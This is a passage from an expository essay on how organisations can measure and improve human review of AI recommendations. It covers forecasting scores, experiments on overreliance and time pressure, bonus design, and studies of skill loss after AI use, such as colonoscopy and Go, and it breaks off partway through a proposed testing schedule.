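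The court can test a reviewer's consistency without knowing the correct answers by giving them the same file twice, a few weeks apart. If the two decisions differ, one of them is wrong, though the test can't reveal a mistake the reviewer makes every time. Inconsistency makes judgements much less accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which the researcher built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians made diagnoses. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because the models were consistent.

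For a one-off decision, such as which AI system to buy, no record of outcomes will build up. Kahneman and Klein suggest a "premortem", in which the team imagines that its plan has been a disaster and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. People find more faults when they assume the plan has failed, and those with doubts get a chance to speak. The exercise is quick, but it only identifies possible problems and gives no evidence that any of them will occur.

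### How forecasters keep score

Forecasters deal with chance by stating probabilities and scoring many of them together. The usual measure, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose two people forecast a series of events, each with a 70 percent chance of happening.

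| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 |

The bolder forecaster does better whenever the event happens, which is most of the time, but loses more than this when it doesn't. In general, if an event has probability *p* and someone forecasts *f*, the average score is

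*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. People therefore get the best average score by saying what they believe.

The first term also makes some questions harder to score well on. Even an ideal forecaster's score averages about 0.05 on events with a 5 percent chance and 0.25 on events with a 50 percent chance. That is another reason to compare people and AIs only on the same questions.

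A fair comparison also needs many questions. After ten of the events in the table, the forecaster who says 90 percent has the better score 15 percent of the time and ties another 23 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the two forecasters would take about 165 questions. A prize for the single best score is therefore a bad idea, because it encourages people to exaggerate and hope to be lucky.

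### Forecasting with an AI's help

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six numbers for the end of December, such as the dollar's value in roubles and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. Everyone could consult an AI while they worked. One group had GPT-4-Turbo with instructions based on the habits of superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Another had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. A comparison group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

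The researchers measured the distance between each forecast and the true number, scaled so that they could average the six questions.

| Assistant | Average error | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, good instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, bad instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Both versions of GPT-4-Turbo significantly reduced error, by 24 and 28 percent, and the difference between them could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded one unusual question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, the well-instructed assistant did significantly better than the badly instructed one, but they decided on that comparison only after seeing the data.

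Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped even though its own forecasts were wrong by 13 to 471 percent when the researchers asked it directly. Its forecast for the number of commercial flights was 46 percent too high, yet the people who used it had the smallest errors of any group on that question, so they can't simply have copied it. They may have used the AI to understand the question or find a sensible range, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the study does not isolate the cause of the improvement. The study also has no group without AI, and six questions are too few to show how the assistants would do on others.

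A newer pilot study suggests that results depend heavily on how people use the AI. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) analysed forecasts by 77 people on live questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The participants worked in teams of three, with or without an AI, but each person gave their own forecasts.

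| How people forecast | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |

The nine people who reasoned with the AI did almost as well as the betting market, which scored 0.035. But Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, according to how they had worked, and those nine were also much more curious and intellectually humble than the other AI users, so telling someone else to work the same way might not help. The average score for all 42 people who had an AI was about 0.136, hardly better than without one. Teammates also discussed the questions, so not all the forecasts were independent.

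The nine people who used the AI to check an earlier guess did worse than if they had said 50 percent every time. Ming describes them as using the AI to firm up their guess instead of challenging it. Because the group was so small and chose to work this way, its results can't show what would happen if an organisation required everyone to answer before seeing the AI's advice.

AI working alone has become much more competitive with human forecasters. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites 2024 Brier scores, where lower is better, from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test. Superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and language models at best 0.122. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute had last collected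 superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimated how they would have done on newer questions.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and AIs on the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (not on the Brier scale). This difference could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places in summer 2026.

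Metaculus scored people and bots separately, so the comparison doesn't show whether professionals would do better with a bot's help. Most organisations don't employ forecasters as good as these professionals, so they have even more reason to score the AI's own forecasts as well as the forecasts staff make with its help.

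## Giving people time and a reason to check

Evidence and feedback improve decisions only if people make the effort to use them. An attorney in the debt court who spends an extra minute checking a file has a minute less for the next one, and usually gets no credit even if the check spares a debtor an unjust judgment.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model this choice. A person sees an AI's answer and can either accept it or work out their own. If they want to earn as much as possible for as little effort as possible, they should accept the AI's answer when

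Relying on the AI's answer has at least as high an expected payoff as working out the answer oneself when this condition holds: AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − cost of effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one).

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of solving the problem feels like losing 1.5 pence. Someone who would be right 90 percent of the time on their own should then accept any AI answer that is at least 65 percent likely to be right. If a right answer earned 30 pence, they should accept only answers that are at least 85 percent likely to be right. This person already knows exactly how accurate the AI is, so more information about its accuracy wouldn't change which answers they accept. They would check more answers if evidence made checking quicker or if being right earned them more.

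### A chatbot that was secretly wrong

People often skip even checks that take a few seconds. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven short puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

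Participants with AI could open a GPT-4o chatbot beside each puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer about half the time and the obvious but wrong answer the rest of the time, always with a short, confident explanation. The first experiment had 359 participants and took place in a laboratory.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
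| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong. People with the chatbot were also 11.7 points more confident on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

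The 79.8 percent figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the mistakes people tend to make anyway. They lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles. Assuming they had no effect when people didn't open the chatbot, they lowered accuracy by about 27 points when people did. So in roughly a third of the cases where someone gave the chatbot's wrong answer, they would otherwise have been right.

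On average, people still scored higher with this chatbot, at about 51 percent, than without it. If they behaved the same way with other chatbots, a chatbot would lower their score only if it was right less than about 36 percent of the time. The result is a reason for concern about what happens when an AI is wrong, but it is a poor estimate of how much harm a mostly accurate one does.

#### Adding pay and feedback

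In the third experiment, 450 people solved the puzzles online. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. The other group got neither the extra pay nor the feedback. Everyone solved one randomly chosen puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No extra pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
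| Followed its right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Right without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

(The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people opened the chatbot.)

People who received pay and feedback rejected more of the AI's wrong answers and followed more of its right ones. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, a far bigger improvement than most interface changes have produced.

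Even so, they accepted 58 percent of the wrong answers. Without pay and feedback, people scored 11.7 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot, and with pay and feedback the gap was 18.7 points. The difference between these gaps could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the gap shrank. Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, but a wrong answer from the chatbot cancelled much of that gain.

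Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. Feedback on its own has had mixed effects on decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that pay reduced overreliance in mazes, but a larger bonus did little in a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025). *Human-AI Complementarity* had people check facts in AI-written sentences and looked at those on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Some people could earn double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 percent right. Without help, accuracy was 68.9 percent for people offered the bonus and 67.3 percent for the others. With search results and quotations from the fact-checker, it was 72.4 percent with the bonus and 73.3 percent without. Neither difference was significant. The bonus also didn't stop people from following the fact-checker's mistakes when they saw its reasoning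 and verdicts.

One explanation is that pay makes people try harder, which helps only if trying harder reveals the mistake, as it did in the mazes. The form of the bonus may matter too, because people qualified after only six sentences, so luck decided much of who earned it. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time has a 42 percent chance of reaching the target on six sentences but only 19 percent on 25.

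### Whether "cognitive surrender" is something new

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave treat AI as a third system of thinking, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. They contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a defined part of a task but stay in charge of the reasoning, as when they use a calculator.

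Those who see a new phenomenon point to how AI differs from earlier sources of help. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw points out that a human expert knows one field and isn't always available, whereas an AI answers questions on almost anything at any time and seldom expresses doubt. Nave adds that people who surrender don't notice that the AI has made the decision. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) similarly argues that calculators and search engines left the reasoning to students, whereas generative AI can do it for them.

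A sceptic would call this ordinary trust. Trusting a source largely means not checking everything it tells you, and nobody could get through a working day without such trust. The participants had good reason to expect a well-known chatbot to solve short puzzles correctly, and no reason to suspect that someone had instructed it to fail. Shaw and Nave themselves write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says that when an AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it".

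The experiments can't settle the dispute because Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from the final answer. They counted it whenever someone opened the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, which happened in 73.2 percent of the cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. That count includes people who checked the answer badly and people who had already made the same mistake. Shaw and Nave also had no group that received the same answers from a human expert or a textbook. Jones and colleagues compared a language model with human advisers, but the humans gave worse explanations.

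Shaw and Nave argue that if people were just trusting a source they thought accurate, feedback about its errors should have weakened that trust. But each person could get at most six answers from the chatbot, about three of them wrong, which is little evidence against a belief they may have formed over months of use.

The experiments show that many people could have caught the mistakes and didn't. The group with pay and feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers, although its puzzles were no easier. For an organisation, that matters more than whether the behaviour deserves a new name. Shaw warns in the interview that people who get good results from AI on one task, such as coding, may start to rely on it for others where it is less accurate.

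### Too little time

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people solved the puzzles either with a limit of 30 seconds each or with no limit.

| Right answers | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Regular users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Regular users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

(Regular users opened the chatbot at least twice. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer.)

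The time limit lowered accuracy whether or not people used the chatbot. Surprisingly, it didn't make them open the chatbot more often or follow more of its wrong answers. But across the three experiments, people with a time limit found the right answer after seeing a wrong one in only 6.2 percent of cases, about 12 percentage points below the usual rate.

Professionals show a similar pattern. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one at a rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it increased their reliance on the AI and made these errors larger. Earlier studies have had mixed results on whether time pressure makes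 people depend more or less on automated advice, so the effect probably varies by task.

A visible countdown can also make people hurry more than they need to. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Without a time limit, people took about 30 seconds per review. When they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn a bonus, they took about 20, and their accuracy fell.

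The debt court's attorneys have four minutes per file, or about 34 seconds for each of the seven requirements in Worledge and colleagues' trial. The students in that trial took about 50 seconds per requirement working alone and about 37 with the assistant. So with the assistant, attorneys might have almost enough time to check its evidence as the students did. But if the court used the time saved to give each attorney more files, they would be as short of time as before, and they could accept the recommendation on the screen in a second.

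### Paying for accuracy instead of disagreement

An organisation worried about overreliance might reward people for thinking independently. Holstein and colleagues tested this approach with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or press a button to classify the photo themselves.

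One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they chose to solve the photograph themselves. The last group earned 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence only if they chose to solve it themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

| Kind of photograph | | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI equally good | Accepted AI's answer | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
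| | Right | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| AI better | Accepted AI's answer | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| | Right | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People better | Accepted AI's answer | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| | Right | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

With either bonus, people accepted the AI's answer less often for all three kinds of photograph, including those on which the AI was better. Yet their accuracy on those photographs rose. This was possible because many people pressed the button to solve the photograph themselves and then entered the AI's answer. The rate was 45.4 percent with the flat bonus, 31.8 percent with the targeted one and 17.3 percent with none. Some had no doubt reached the same answer on their own, but one participant explained that when the AI agreed, "I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment".

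Overall accuracy was 64.3 percent without a bonus, 63.2 percent with the flat bonus and 65.3 percent with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but their test seems far too lenient. Even the 7.5-point gain on photographs where people were better is only a quarter of a standard deviation, and a difference of that size between two groups of 60 would arise by chance about one time in six. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Those offered it classified about 24 photographs in five minutes, compared with 25 without a bonus and 27 with the flat one, so they got slightly fewer right in total.

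#### How a flat bonus backfires

Rewarding people for every override would be even worse. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer can tell roughly how likely the AI is to be right on each.

| AI's chance of being right | Cases | Right if the reviewer accepts | Right if the reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| 65% | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 6 |

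If each right decision earns 10 points, the reviewer does best by overriding the AI only in the last ten cases. This gives 63 + 13 + 6 = 82 right decisions, for which the organisation awards 820 points.

If the organisation adds 4 points for every override, accepting the AI's answer on the middle 20 cases earns 6.5 points on average, while overriding it earns 3.5 + 4 = 7.5. The reviewer therefore overrides those too, and the number of right decisions falls to 63 + 7 + 6 = 76, fewer than the AI would get alone. The organisation awards 880 points for this worse result.

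Paying the bonus only for correct overrides is safer. With a 4-point bonus, overriding one of the middle cases would earn only 0.35 × 14 = 4.9 points on average, so the reviewer would accept the AI's answer. But with a 10-point bonus it would earn 7, and the reviewer would again gain by overriding. The reward should therefore depend on whether the final decision is right, not on whether it agrees with the AI.

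In the debt court, this means scoring attorneys on planted or audited files. Scoring them only on the percentage they get right would give them little reason to check, because if the assistant is right 95 percent of the time, an attorney who accepts everything scores 95 percent. The court can take off more points for mistakes that do more harm, such as letting an expired claim through. But if it takes off far more than the harm justifies, attorneys will reject sound claims to protect their scores.

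Penalties are also unlikely to help when people have no way of finding the mistake. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, people earned 50 cents for each right answer, and in one condition they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. The penalty didn't help them use the advice better. People working alone do hardly better than chance on these hotel reviews, so even with a penalty they had little ability to draw on.

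### Letting people say "I don't know"

Sometimes people should decline to make a decision and pass the case to someone else. AI advice can make them much less willing to do this. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so that following its advice could not count as sensible reliance on an accurate source.

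In the first experiment, people declined 36 percent of the questions without AI and 6 percent when they could consult it. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. Across the later experiments, people who earned nothing for accuracy were right 27.5 percent of the time without AI and 9.2 percent with it. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

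The researchers then paid some people 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this before every question.

| With money at stake | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| With AI | 8% | 16% | 76% |

These rates imply an average loss of half a cent per question without AI and 6 cents with it. Declining every question would have cost nothing. Having money at stake helped somewhat, since people with AI but nothing at stake declined only 2 percent of the questions and were right on 11 percent. People with AI also consulted it less often when money was at stake. In another experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, people declined just as rarely.

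Nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong with an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, declining less often would mostly be sensible. The finding matters most for the hardest cases, where both the person and the AI are likely to be wrong.

The debt court's screen offers only two answers, so a reviewer who can't tell which is right has to guess or follow the assistant. A third button, "Can't tell", could send the file to a senior attorney. If a right answer earns *G* points, a wrong one loses *L* and "Can't tell" scores zero, a reviewer should answer only when their chance of being right is above *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If *G* is 1 and *L* is 3, they should be more than 75 percent sure. The court can set *G* and *L* to suit the time its senior attorneys have.

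### Signs that nobody is checking

The clearest sign that a reviewer hasn't checked a recommendation is a review time too short for reading. At about 240 words a minute, a 60-word passage takes 15 seconds to read, so a reviewer who accepts the recommendation five seconds after the passage appears hasn't read it properly. An organisation can set a realistic minimum by timing a few careful people on the same kind of file, then count how many everyday decisions are faster. A long review time is much weaker evidence that someone did check, because the file may have been open while the reviewer did something else.

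Reviewers who check the evidence should also take longer when it contradicts the recommendation. If they spend as long on planted files with a wrong recommendation as on files with a right one, they probably aren't comparing the recommendation with the evidence. Acceptance rates that rise towards the end of a shift or just before a deadline suggest that people check only when they have time.

The organisation should monitor a new bonus from the first day. People are working for the bonus if overrides rise but correct overrides don't, or if they start choosing to solve cases themselves and then enter the AI's answer. If "Can't tell" almost disappears when the assistant is introduced, an expert should look at the kinds of cases that reviewers used to mark that way, to find out whether they have become easier or people have stopped admitting that they are hard.

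When review times are too short, managers should look at the workload before blaming the reviewers. The court can test whether time is the problem by giving some attorneys fewer files for a month and comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

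## Whether people judge better once the AI is taken away

An attorney may decide well for years with the court's assistant but get worse at reading a file alone.

To find out whether this is happening, an evaluator tests people alone, lets them work with the AI, and then tests them alone again on new cases, alongside a comparison group that practises without AI. The effect on skill is

(change in the AI group's unaided score) − (change in the comparison group's unaided score).

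The comparison group is needed because people get better with practice alone. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people put six objects in order from a set of clues, and scored them by how many objects they placed correctly per minute. They randomly assigned people to three groups for the middle stage. Two groups could give up a fraction of a point to have an AI reveal one object's position, with a larger deduction for one group than the other. The third group had no AI help.

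| Help in the middle stage | Improvement in unaided score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.95 |
| Expensive | 1.66 |
| Cheap | 1.32 |

People without AI improved more than those with cheap help, though the difference of 0.63 could be due to chance. Someone who tested only the group with cheap help would see a large improvement and might credit the AI. There is firmer evidence that cheap help left people slower. In the last stage, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the group that had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had received none.

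### Why scores with the AI predict little

A score with the AI includes work that the AI did. When Wu and colleagues predicted final scores from scores in the middle stage, their predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for people who had not. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), an experiment with a game, people who scored higher with an AI's help tended to score lower alone (a correlation of −0.31), possibly because the weakest players relied on the AI most. People who had played with the AI also rated their unaided play as more successful than people who had never had it rated theirs, though they did not reliably play better.

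*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) shows how far students' scores with AI can differ from their scores without it. In this trial, nearly a thousand high school students practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or with no AI. They then took an exam without help.

| Practised with | Grades in practice, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
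|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | Little or no loss |

A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have approved of both chatbots. The version with hints raised those grades by 127 percent and avoided most of the harm, but it didn't clearly improve exam results.

### How much help people chose to use

An earlier puzzle experiment by the same team (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*) shows why it matters whether researchers or participants decide how much help people get. The researchers randomly assigned 132 people to solve similar puzzles with no AI, an AI that revealed one position on request, or an AI that revealed three. The AI was always right, and those with an AI decided how often to ask.

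The researchers compared each AI user with someone who had never asked for help but had been about as fast and accurate at the start. Heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40 percent of the puzzles, later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while their matches placed 4.99 correctly in 78 seconds. Light users did about as well as their matches.

This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the difference. Two people who start at the same level may learn at different speeds, and the slower learner has more reason to ask for help. The later experiment varied the price of help partly to get around this problem, but a lower price didn't lead to a statistically significant increase in how often people asked, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether heavy use was the cause.

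The amount of information per request was random, so that comparison is fairer. The AI that revealed three positions raised scores while people had it and did not lower them afterwards on average. The AI that revealed one position didn't help at the time, and people who had it scored lower afterwards than people who had had no AI. (The gain with three positions and the later loss with one both narrowly miss the usual standard of significance.)

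In the group with the more informative AI, people who had started in the stronger half ended up 2.6 objects per minute ahead of those who had started in the weaker half, compared with a gap of 1.5 in the group without AI. The weaker half asked for help sooner and more often, and were slightly more likely to believe they had found a strategy.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that using AI can make people perform worse once it is taken away, at least for a few minutes. In the first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then everyone worked on three more without it. On those three, the people who had been given GPT-5 got 57 percent right and skipped 20 percent, while the others got 74 percent right and skipped 11 percent.

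But the comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The researchers kept 97 percent of the AI group and only 74 percent of the other group. A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, excluded people based on a test given before the AI was available. The gap shrank to six points (71 against 77 percent) but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

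Participants earned nothing extra for right answers and lost the AI without warning, so some may have been less willing to try rather than less able. The experiments also don't show whether the loss lasts until the next day. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports less study time and less learning on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years, but the study is observational.

In the second experiment, people also reported how they had used the AI.

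| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| Comparison group without AI | – | 77% |

The groups had similar scores before they had access to the AI. But people chose how to use it, and those who wanted to solve the problems themselves probably also tried harder at the end.

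### Doctors who look for polyps

The best-known evidence that professionals may lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and a standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

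| Period | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations rose by almost three-quarters. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients may still have differed after the adjustment, and that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking.

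The last row of the table is also a reason for caution. This kind of AI raises detection in most trials, so if detection was below its old level even with the AI on, busier doctors or different patients may have lowered the rates both with and without it. In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) rates this kind of evidence as a signal, which is a reason to investigate but not yet a demonstrated effect.

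A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (June 2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
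| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, neither group's unaided rate had changed significantly. The intervals rule out a relative loss as large as the Polish one, but not a smaller one. The study had no comparison group, and the less experienced doctors' last stage came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

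Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A Japanese study, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, counts against this explanation. One hospital had the AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. That study wasn't randomised either, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI. The three studies make a large, lasting loss among experienced doctors look unlikely, but a small or temporary one remains possible.

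### Go after superhuman programs

Professional Go players offer the most encouraging example, because they compete without AI help. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a program stronger than any human to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning. Players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves were good more often than new moves had been in the past.

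There is no comparison group of professionals who never had such programs, so other changes in training may have contributed. Players may also have memorised some of the programs' moves without understanding them. But they had to choose those moves themselves during a game, which counts as unaided skill here.

### What distinguishes the gains

Go players can decide on a move, then ask a program about it and find out within seconds whether it was good. Few other settings give learners such quick and reliable feedback. The example of Go suggests that people learn from AI when they try first, get hints instead of answers, and soon find out whether they were right.

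Some experiments support parts of this explanation. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly gave 274 people mathematics hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only the people given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given no help. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, reported by The Decoder, people learned more from GPT-4's explanations than from seeing only the right answers. Those who tried the problems before reading the explanations learned the most.

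Several results don't fit so well:

- Kumar and colleagues found that explanations also helped people who read them *before* trying, so an earlier attempt isn't always necessary.
- The puzzle AI that revealed one position gave less of the answer away than the one that revealed three, yet people learned less with it. One position says nothing about how to solve the puzzle.
- People in the puzzle and fraction experiments saw the correct solution if they got a problem wrong, and those who relied on the AI still did worse later.
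- The colonoscopy AI marks the polyp outright, but the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss.
- The AI critique of people's reasons for judging house prices came after an attempt and hid the AI's answer, but had no significant effect on later unaided judgement.

A simpler explanation fits more of these cases. People keep or build a skill if they keep doing the work it involves. A doctor still has to steer the camera and search the bowel wall while the AI runs. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem does no arithmetic, and the feedback then shows only that the AI was right. In the later puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues estimated that people who spent more of their time working alone gained more skill, while the number of requests made no clear difference once they accounted for time spent working alone. In the game experiment, the people who had explained their thinking to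 the AI most often were the only group that later did significantly better than people without AI.

In both cases, however, people chose how much to think. No experiment here separately varies whether people try first, what kind of help they get and how soon they get feedback, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Hints also look better when compared with no help, as in Pardos and Bhandari's experiment, than when compared with ordinary study. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a protocol for such tests, also cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it but neither harmed nor improved their skill afterwards.

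### How software students lost and regained their judgement

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) describe what losing judgement can feel like. They surveyed 43 senior students at a Canadian university and held four focus groups. The students had spent a semester building web applications in teams, and the course encouraged them to use AI.

Some students first let the AI decide how to structure the software, then accepted code they couldn't evaluate. When something broke, they didn't understand their own program well enough to fix it, so they had to rely on the AI even more. They described shame, frustration and a loss of interest in the work. One called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter". Students blamed unfamiliar technology, fixed deadlines and the expectation that they would use AI.

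Others kept their judgement or got it back, usually by learning the technology the AI was using. They asked for small pieces of code they could test, edited the AI's plan before it wrote anything, and had it explain what it had written. Some said more relaxed deadlines and a lecture and lab session on working with AI had given them the opportunity to do this.

The study didn't test the students' skill or compare them with students who had no AI, so it can't show that any of these habits helps. Its most useful lesson for an organisation may be that multiple-choice survey questions didn't reveal the problem, which appeared only when students described their work in their own words. A manager could ask someone to explain, without the AI, how a piece of their recent work works and what would break if one part changed.

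### A schedule for practice and testing

The debt court could test its attorneys as follows, using files with known answers.

| When | What attorneys do |
|---|---|
| Before the assistant arrives | Decide 30 files alone |
| First three months | Half of them, chosen at random, use the assistant |
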